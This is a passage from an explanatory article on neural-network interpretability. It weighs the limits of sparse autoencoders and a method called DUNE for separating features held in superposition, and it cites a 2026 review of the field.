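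*DUNE* has its own drawbacks. It is slightly slower than standard sparse autoencoders, at 436 milliseconds per batch against 408 to 416. Sub-units can be negative and are rarely inactive, and several sub-units from different units may encode the same concept. The method currently covers only fully connected layers and one-by-one convolutions, so it could not directly split the five-by-five filters of InceptionV1's curve detectors. Because it works within single units, it can separate a unit's responses to cats and cars, but it cannot combine the parts of a car feature spread across ten dog detectors.

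### Do learned features describe the network?

The evidence for superposition is strongest in toy models, where Elhage and colleagues supplied the features themselves and could compare the network's directions with them. For photographs, there is no known list of features to compare against. A sparse autoencoder assumes that activations are sums of a few directions, and it returns directions whether or not that is true. Clear features in its output are consistent with superposition but don't establish how many features the network has.

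Even if the assumption is right, the penalty on total activation can lead an autoencoder to learn the wrong directions. In the triangle example, features 1 and 2 together produce the hidden values (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with the correct directions needs two activations of 1 to reconstruct these values, for a total of 2, while one that had learned the direction (0.5, 0.87) would need only a single activation of 1. If the two features often occur together, training may therefore add a combined feature that was never in the input.

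It is also hard to give a direction a fixed meaning, because its effect can change with the size of the activations. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that scaling up the activations in one layer of a nonlinear network can switch later units on or off. A label that fits moderate activations may therefore fail for strong ones.

Learned features need the same tests as units. Someone who calls a feature a curve detector should plot its response to drawn curves, as Gorton did, and count its hits and false alarms over a whole dataset. To test whether the network uses the feature, one can subtract f_i(x)d_i from the activations and measure the loss for each class. The same tests should be run on units and random directions for comparison. Without that comparison, coherent top images don't distinguish a feature from Szegedy and colleagues' random directions, which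 also had them.

Researchers also need to examine what an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The basic autoencoder in the DINOv2 comparison left out about half of the variance and lowered accuracy by nearly seven points. An explanation of only its features would omit whatever produced those seven points, much as a catalogue of labelled units omits the unlabelled ones.

Current opinion is therefore cautious. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list superposition among the field's core hypotheses. They credit sparse autoencoders with making it possible to extract features from models with billions of parameters, but they also devote a section to the method's failures. These include features that never activate, duplicate features, features that split or absorb one another, and features that change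 when training starts from different random weights.

Barez and colleagues also cite recent calls for claims about a network's internals to be falsifiable and reproducible. Much of the work they survey concerns transformers, and they list transfer to other architectures as an open problem. The study of polysemantic units largely began with convolutional networks, which now receive less attention. However, InceptionV1's early layers are among the few places where researchers can check a learned feature against units that others have already examined by hand.
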